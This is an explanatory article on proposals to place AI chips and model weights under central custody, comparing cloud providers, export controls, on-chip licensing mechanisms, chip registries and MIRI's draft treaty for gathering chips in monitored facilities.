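# Central custody of AI chips, model weights and weapons materials

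## What custody means and what a custodian would hold

Central custody of AI is the idea that one body should hold the chips or trained models that many owners, mostly private companies, now hold. The body might be an international agency, a government, a joint project of several countries or a regulated company. The idea borrows from older arrangements for uranium and plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, for finished warheads and for the last stocks of the smallpox virus. Custody means physically possessing a thing, being responsible for guarding it and controlling who can reach it. The custodian is the body that has custody, whether or not it owns the thing or may decide how it is used.

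Public debate about central custody tends to leave unclear what would change hands. In 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run artificial intelligence". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the phrase lumps together the state funding, building, managing and supervising AI with keeping data and technology under Italian control, which a private firm could in theory do. The word "nationalisation" causes similar confusion in the American debate, where it keeps coming up even though, on Il Foglio's reading, neither Dario Amodei of Anthropic nor Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked for it.

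### Four things that can come apart

Possession is having the thing in one's building or hands. Title is legal ownership. Access is the practical ability to reach the thing, in person or over a network. Use authority is the right to decide when anyone may use it and for what purpose. A bicycle's owner usually has all four, so people rarely distinguish them.

A bank's safe-deposit vault separates custody, ownership and access. Suppose a woman rents a box for her jewellery and lets her son open it. The bank keeps the box in its vault and must take reasonable care against loss, but the woman still owns the jewellery. Opening the box takes two keys, one held by the bank and one by the customer, according to *Consigned Items and Other Customer Services*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. Minnesota's rules also require the rental agreement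 to name everyone who may enter, and they forbid the bank from ever keeping a customer's key (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, 2014). The son therefore has access, but his mother decides whether he may sell the jewellery.

A safe deposit box can be opened without the renter's permission if there is a court order or search warrant, if the rent is unpaid, or if the branch closes. The OCC says that at least two people should then generally be present to list the contents. A custody arrangement for AI needs a similar list of exceptions, which may well be the most contested part of the document.

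The vault is a poor model in one respect, since the customer does not have to tell the bank what is in the box. The bank can protect the contents from burglars without knowing what they are, but it can do very little about a customer who stores something illegal. Similarly, a chip custodian that guarded the building but never asked what the chips were computing could protect them from theft but do very little about a customer who misused them.

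Cloud computing splits the four in a similar way. The provider holds the chips, and the customer reaches them over a network and chooses what to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip can generally shut everyone else out, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. Custody proposals therefore focus more on where chips are than on who owns them. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty for consolidation, which means gathering scattered chips into fewer, monitored facilities. Under the treaty's notes, private owners would keep title to their chips. Someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre, but would continue to use it remotely.

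An outside party could also take authority over a chip's use away from the holder without moving the chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a chip with a built-in co-processor that needs a steady supply of signed certificates from an outside party. If the certificates stop, the chip slows down or stops working. Features like this, which report or limit a chip's use wherever it is, are called on-chip mechanisms. They would reduce the need to gather chips physically, but by the estimate in the treaty notes, versions that could withstand a capable state are still two to five years away.

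### Chips, training and weights

The chips a custodian would hold are accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Google's tensor processing unit is a narrower design for the same sort of work. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, explains that a GPU needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Vendors therefore often sell GPUs already mounted in server racks. In practice, a custodian of chips would be looking after data centres, which are large facilities full of these racks and the networking, power and cooling to run them.

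A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training produces a finished set of weights, which is a computer file.

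Running the model (called "inference") means using that file to answer a question or carry out a task. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, although serving millions of users can use more chips than training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies give the example of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Running at half their peak speed, on low-precision numbers, they would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25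 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 16 H100s would need forty years to perform that many operations, and 10,000 would need a little more than three weeks. That difference is the main argument for controlling big clusters and leaving small ones alone.

### Why chips are easier to keep than weights

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips can also be counted, and while one person is using a chip, nobody else can. An intruder who breaks into a cluster over the network loses access once the operator notices and removes them.

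Few firms make advanced AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and others. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, noting that each dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. With so few manufacturers, a custodian could start with chips as they leave the factory.

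*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when a resource is trivial to meter and to deny, somebody is likely to close it off to others, and sharing becomes the exception. The same properties that make chips easy to guard also make them easy to monopolise, whoever the custodian is.

AI has also become harder to control physically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many projects now depend less on big central sites, partly because developers have become better at spreading work across several data centres and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". And finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it.

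Weights are a much worse fit for custody. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the custodian still has the weights but no longer has the only copy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability, noting that copies can spread around the world within hours. No one can recall them afterwards. Open-weight models can't be taken into custody at all, because anyone can download their weights. Even if the file is perfectly guarded, a customer who can only send questions and read answers may still reproduce part of the model's capability by training another model on those answers, which is called distillation.

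The main technical answer is to tie the weights to hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting weights so that only chips holding particular secret keys can decrypt and run them. Another scheme splits the weights between two parties, so that an internationally monitored data centre performs a small but indispensable part of every computation. Either scheme would make weights behave a little more like a physical object. But unless designers harden the chips considerably, someone with physical access to one could probably extract its key and defeat the encryption, so custody of the weights would depend on custody of the chips.

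### Who the custodian might be

The international agency is the most ambitious candidate and the least like a custodian. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would allow no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, but would not hold them. Keeping the chips in the agency's own buildings, under its own guards, would be a further step.

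A national custodian would be a government that takes the most advanced AI development under its direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a single US project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, without taking a view on whether the project should exist. One of the paper's footnotes suggests that the government might not need to own AI companies to control frontier development. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, it would let the government take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model, though courts or Congress might not allow this.

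In Belfield's version of the joint project, the United States would work with its allies and the leading companies. Allies would share the cost, the clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would handle security. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. In one variant, custody of the chips would stay central, but the project would give finished weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which would hold, adapt and run them.

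Regulating companies is the option closest to present practice. A regulated company keeps its chips and models, but it must meet set security standards and tell the government before a large training run. It might later need permission for such a run. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate the newest chips.

### What custody is supposed to achieve

Advocates claim three benefits: custody would prevent theft, prevent forbidden use, and let rivals see that everyone is keeping to the rules.

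Theft is mainly a concern for model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that because many of a model's safeguards are built into its weights, a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

Forbidden use is a different danger because the rightful owner may be the one responsible. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A custodian that can see what the chips are doing and turn them off could stop a banned run before it finishes, while a regulator with neither power would learn of it later, if at all.

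The third benefit is to states that do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues argue that if registration were voluntary, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. If chips were kept in declared places, inspectors could at least count them. Belfield similarly argues that partners in the joint project would have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much computing it would use, so a secret run would be harder to arrange than in a purely national project.

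These aims conflict. Good protection against spies requires letting few people in, while a rival wants its own people let in. Belfield ranks a national project above private and allied ones for security, and last for being peaceful and non-adversarial. These rankings are Belfield's judgements and aren't based on measurement, but the conflict looks real, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

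### Licences, inspectors and shareholders

Licensing differs from custody because the licensee keeps the licensed item. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department was reportedly considering a rule that would have made chip-export licences depend on how much computing power the buyer wanted. It withdrew the rule before issuing it, according to an account from Fudan University. The rule would have let the government decide who could acquire chips, but buyers would still have housed and guarded them.

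Inspectors look, count and report, but if they find a breach, they have to persuade somebody else to act on it. The keeper of a register has an even smaller role. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit that would hold only an up-to-date list of AI chips and their owners. The "chain of custody" in Belfield's proposals is also a record, despite its name. It shows who is responsible for each chip at each stage, so that the last holder takes the blame if a chip goes missing.

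When a government takes a stake in a company, legal ownership changes, but possibly nothing else does. The US government has taken a 10% stake in Intel and a "golden share" (one that carries special rights) in US Steel, which Nippon Steel owns. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that an interviewer asked Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in September 2026 whether AI companies should be next, and he replied, "I hope not." If the government did take a stake in an AI company, the same engineers would keep the same passwords unless the terms of the stake said otherwise.

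## Chips in private data centres and clouds

Very large American companies already have custody of most AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are called "hyperscalers" because of the size of their data centres. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs of its own design.

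Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. That count excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total including both at about 2.8 million, but describes this figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest AI sites, with the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts by August, according to Epoch's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing capacity on 18% of the power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt.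 Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and Colossus 2 to pass 1.8 million a year before that, so the ratio of their computing capacities would hardly change.

Much of this information comes from satellite photographs. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on a Spanish technology site, explains how Epoch's analysts measured the cooling equipment at Horinger to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the buildings could use. They arrived at 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running. For comparison, the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. The analysts then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Outsiders can therefore find a large site and roughly estimate its size without anyone's permission.

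These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, passed a million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

### Renting chips

The companies that train the best-known models mostly don't own the chips they train them on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than a million. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part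 of Colossus 2.

More parties than one owner and one renter can have a stake in the same chips. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller specialist firms and then rents them out again. Outside investors co-own some data centres, and an owner may have pledged a cluster to lenders as collateral.

A cloud customer opens an account, picks a type and number of chips, sends its code and data over the network, and pays by the chip-hour. The provider runs the building and replaces whatever breaks. To bill the customer, the provider has to know which chips the customer used, for how long and how it connected them. It also records power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering literature on such records. Software trained on them has told AI training apart from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. But those customers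 were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who were.

A provider cannot tell from billing records what a model is learning. It would have to look at the customer's code or data, and customers pay for the assurance that it won't. Some recent chips can also run a job in a sealed-off area that even the chip's owner cannot read. This keeps the customer's secrets from the custodian, whether or not the customer is honest.

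Providers routinely turn customers away, limit how many chips they get and suspend their accounts, but a customer can go elsewhere. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have split the work into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP and spread them across providers. Each job would have been at the bottom of the range in which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval. One proposal would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold. This would still fail against a customer with five accounts at five companies, unless the companies share their records.

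The table compares private holders with a public body that took chips into its own keeping.

| | Owner-operator | Cloud provider | Public custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The company | The provider | The agency or government |
| Title | The company, sometimes with co-investors | The provider, or a firm it rents from | Could stay with private owners |
| Access | The company's own staff | Customers over the network, technicians in person | Whomever the custodian admits |
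| Use authority | The company, within the law | The customer, until the provider refuses or cuts it off | Whoever the founding law or treaty names |

SpaceX fits both of the first two columns in the same building. Cloud providers are already custodians in practice, with most of the powers that a public custodian would need. They differ from a public custodian in whom they answer to, and they have no general duty to ask what a computing job is for.

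If a cloud provider fails or cheats, the customer's main protections are its contract and its other providers. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its three earlier providers, so no single provider can shut it down. The public has less protection, since a provider may knowingly rent to a dangerous customer unless a government has prohibited it.

### What governments can already require

Governments have so far relied on export licences, reporting duties and customer checks. The broadest American reporting scheme came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It covered clusters with sufficiently fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Cloud companies had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The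 European Union's AI Act still puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Both schemes depend on self-reported figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

Export controls have had more force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal the text. For eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

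Tighter controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier export limits, temporarily halted the company's official sales to China, but by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 there. The licensing rule that the Commerce Department was reportedly considering in March 2026 never took effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out the rule now in force in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which dates from 19 November 2026. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, and is narrower than the rule it replaced. It is an "interim final rule", so it already binds exporters, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

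According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China or other restricted countries, wherever they operate. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

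The larger change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also takes account of numerical precision. That is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Although this is a small number by commercial standards, 750 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in sixteen days and match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about ten months.

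Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the limit, which covers data centres that operate as one pool. A data centre in an allied country may also need a new licence if it signs a Chinese tenant after the chips arrive, even if the chips themselves stay the same. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt.

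Suppliers must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, the US government will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. This gives the government something close to a custodian's veto over chips it has never held, although it sees only what private companies have learned and kept on file.

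Lawyers expect disputes about past conduct. The agency now says its older rules always covered chips whose main remote user was a restricted company, even if another firm owned them, and it wants companies that read the rules differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable".

Private custody has also failed to prevent smuggling. Grunewald and Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024, though with wide uncertainty. A licence governs the first sale, but enforcement after that depends on someone noticing that the chips are missing.

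### Overseeing chips where they stand

The main alternative to central custody is to leave chips with their owners and track them more closely. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections while keeping access to civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposed agreement, only countries that accepted the safeguards of a new international AI agency could import the most advanced chips.

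The first step is a registry. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity at the factory, and the registry records where it is and who has it. This is feasible because so few factories make the chips. Ansari puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023, including those a few generations behind the best. The identity is harder to establish, because anyone can copy a printed serial number. Researchers have looked at using tiny manufacturing irregularities as a fingerprint, but that needs more work.

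The seller and buyer log every transfer of a chip in chain-of-custody records, from the factory to the chip's destruction. Random audits test whether the records are true. If a company has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 1,000 of them, an auditor who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random from the register, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has sold only 100, the chance falls to 26%. Such audits are likely to catch bulk smuggling but will usually miss the loss of a small cluster. Yet 100 H100s would be six times what Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

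Inspectors can confirm that a chip is in its rack, but not what it has been used for, so Belfield suggests regular usage reports from the largest data centres. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return the solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was free but nothing about the computation. Inspectors can later compare the reports with what they find on site.

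### Controls inside the chip

Designers could build part of this oversight into the hardware, and a chip's location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that setting up several dozen such servers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

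Measuring use is harder. The cheapest method would use the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia's engineers added these for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

Petrie has designed a tougher system that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip computes and is topped up by a signed licence from outside. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts, based on evidence from smartcards and payment terminals, that such small blocks have room for defences against electrical attacks.

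The most ambitious design is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", from Petrie and colleagues. It places a second processor next to the AI chip and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the second processor, which counts the operations and checks whether the licence allows them. It also produces signed records that the owner can use to show an inspector, for example, how much computing a training run used or that a certain kind of operation never took place. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

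A single enclosure lets designers put all their protection in one place, but an attacker then has only one thing to defeat. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may sacrifice some security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

Whoever signs the licences would hold use authority under either of Petrie's licensing designs. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all, or a majority, of a group of governments, which would make it harder for one government to abuse the power. But chips around the world could then stop if a quarrel or a technical fault kept enough governments from signing. How long to wait for a missing signature is still an open design question.

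### What is ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty mechanisms, some in more than one version. Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the main ratings.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training jobs when customers cooperate; power monitoring; physical inspection; suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting duties |
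| Needs engineering work | Customer checks across providers; chip registries; location by signal delay; limits on cluster size; full control over chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; proving what a training run did; flexHEG; off-switches and licences built into the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed; chips with built-in networking limits |

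Ansari's main finding is that most of the mechanisms that work today suit a government dealing with companies on its own territory, while a treaty between rivals would need mechanisms from the lower half of the table. A mechanism rated "deployable" may still work poorly, as the smuggling figures show. The law on customer checks has since moved ahead of the engineering, because the November rule makes suppliers ask about these checks whether or not providers have any way to pool what they know.

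How strong a mechanism must be depends on the opponent. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly use software tricks, which existing protections can largely stop. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use. A state could open chips up and rewire them, but doing that to each of thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. Ansari thinks a state would be more likely to plant a flaw at the factory. On this view, the sensible standard is the one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material, under which an inspected country can cheat but will probably leave evidence. That seems right for a treaty whose members fear being caught, but it offers less protection against a government that has decided to openly break the treaty.

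Another difficulty is the time on-chip counting would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and 4 more years before enough chips have it, or five and a half to eight years in total. Advocates of moving chips into monitored facilities begin their argument with this delay.

The second part of that estimate may be too pessimistic. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If growth continued at that pace and every new chip carried the mechanism, chips without it would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. But those older chips could still train powerful models. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 10,000 of them could train a model like GPT-4 in less than a month.

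Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using machines scattered across continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Distributed training of this kind weakens any detection method that relies on finding big clusters or heavy network traffic. It affects a chip registry less, because a registry tracks each chip regardless of what the chip is connected to.

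### Surveillance and incumbents

Critics object that all this would amount to surveillance. A regulator who knows who holds every advanced chip, and how heavily each is used, knows a lot about companies' plans and other countries' research. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing computing power, warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry.

Defenders reply that oversight need not collect much information. Providers already keep billing records and can add up a customer's chip-hours without reading any code. The puzzle method reveals only whether a chip was free. This is a decent answer for registries and usage reports, but it is less convincing for stronger checks. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension".

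Privacy safeguards do not address the worry about a remote off-switch, which is about power more than privacy. A country that imports its chips would have to trust the licensor, most likely the United States, not to turn them off during a dispute. Sharing control of the switch among several governments would help, but nobody has worked out a detailed scheme. The nuclear precedent is little help, because the IAEA inspects by consent and cannot shut down reactors remotely.

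The other complaint is that controls favour companies that are already big, because they can afford lawyers and will help write the rules. Belfield answers that a high threshold would apply to only a few firms, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. That holds as long as the threshold stays high. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and if regulators lower the threshold to keep up, the controls will start to cover universities and small businesses.

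Rules can favour some companies by means other than compliance costs, as the rule now in force does. Companies with headquarters in the United States need no licence for chips going to the five newly listed countries, as long as they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian or Brazilian competitor needs a licence for the same chip. Chip designers in some countries, including Israel, also lose a route to approval that designers in more favoured countries keep. The bias comes from the exemptions rather than the record-keeping, since a registry could treat every owner alike. Gathering the chips in one place would not remove the bias, because the custodian would still have to decide who gets to use them first.

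## A draft treaty to gather AI chips in monitored facilities

Until chips can reliably report their own use, governments can check them only by knowing where they are and sending someone to look. The most detailed plan for this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on MIRI's technical governance team, define this as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades, but accept that no government is ready to sign the treaty.

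The plan exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, where the drafters warn that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues published the other version in November 2025. It looks like a reworking of the website version, since many articles match almost word for word and one note still refers to the website version's supervising body. The two have the same limits on chips and training and differ mainly in who would be in charge.

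| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body |
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council must agree | Every council member must agree |
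| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May start if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a breach | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and the agency may watch | 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval |
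| Cap on yearly chip production | None | The council may set one |
| Amendments | Any member state can block one | The council decides by consensus |

The November version gives most of the power to the United States and China, which any such agreement would need. A council of two can change the rules quickly, and no small state can delay it. But read literally, the consensus rule would let the United States veto an inspection of a suspected American site, and let China veto one of a Chinese site. Under the website's version, a majority of the council could order either inspection. The November draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification programmes, with full access to everything the technical body learns. Each could then at least document its suspicions, though it might not be able to inspect the site.

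### Which chips would move

Both drafts apply to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are in machines that can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips is over the limit, as is every supercomputer.

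Every covered cluster would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the supervising body. Most chips would stay where they are. An existing data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become a monitored facility if its operator installed the necessary security equipment and let inspectors in. The chips would have to leave only if the building could not be secured. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely.

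The chips could stay privately owned in either case. Governments might offer to buy chips from owners who would rather sell, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that if an American owner refused, the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

The company would still possess the chips and guard them day to day. The supervising body would gain a right of entry and a veto over what the chips do, so it would be only a partial custodian. Owners also could not ship a rack to another town without two weeks' notice, or throw chips away. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

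### The arithmetic of sixteen chips

The draft treaty requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24 FLOP. The drafters chose the cluster limit with these thresholds in mind, so an unmonitored cluster should be too small to reach 10^24 FLOP in a reasonable time.

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8). Real training jobs waste some of this capacity while chips wait for data, so the drafters assume 50% utilisation:

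16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) = 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) = 63.1 million seconds, or 2 years

With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would need 14.6 days and four years, respectively. The drafts count an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so using 8-bit numbers does not reduce the number of operations counted.

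A small company with 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in a week without being monitored. The drafters accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the upper threshold would take two years of continuous running, which they call "somewhat impractical". That is a fairly weak assurance for a rule meant to prevent human extinction. The book itself describes a limit half as high as clearly safe, and the drafters say the supervising body might have to lower the limit to eight chips. Each reduction would bring many more owners under the rule and make their chips harder to find.

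### Finding and declaring them

Each government would first have 120 days from the treaty taking effect to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

Officials would then check the reports against other evidence. Chip designers and server makers such as Nvidia, Huawei, Dell and Supermicro have sales records, and the technicians who install cooling systems know which buildings they have worked in. A site with 10,000 H100s needs 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can see its substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody has converted one into a secret data centre.

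None of this helps much with a cluster of 100 chips, which draws about 70 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. At that size, Scher and colleagues would rely on payments to owners who come forward, surveillance of the black market, and sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers. Foreign inspectors could hardly run a sting in another country, so they would depend more on whistleblowers.

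The table combines the drafters' views on detection with the training times from their appendix, which assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
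| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | May be quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Probably challenging | Year 2 |

The ratings for the largest sites seem right. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger campus from outside, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better. The ratings lower down are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide something.

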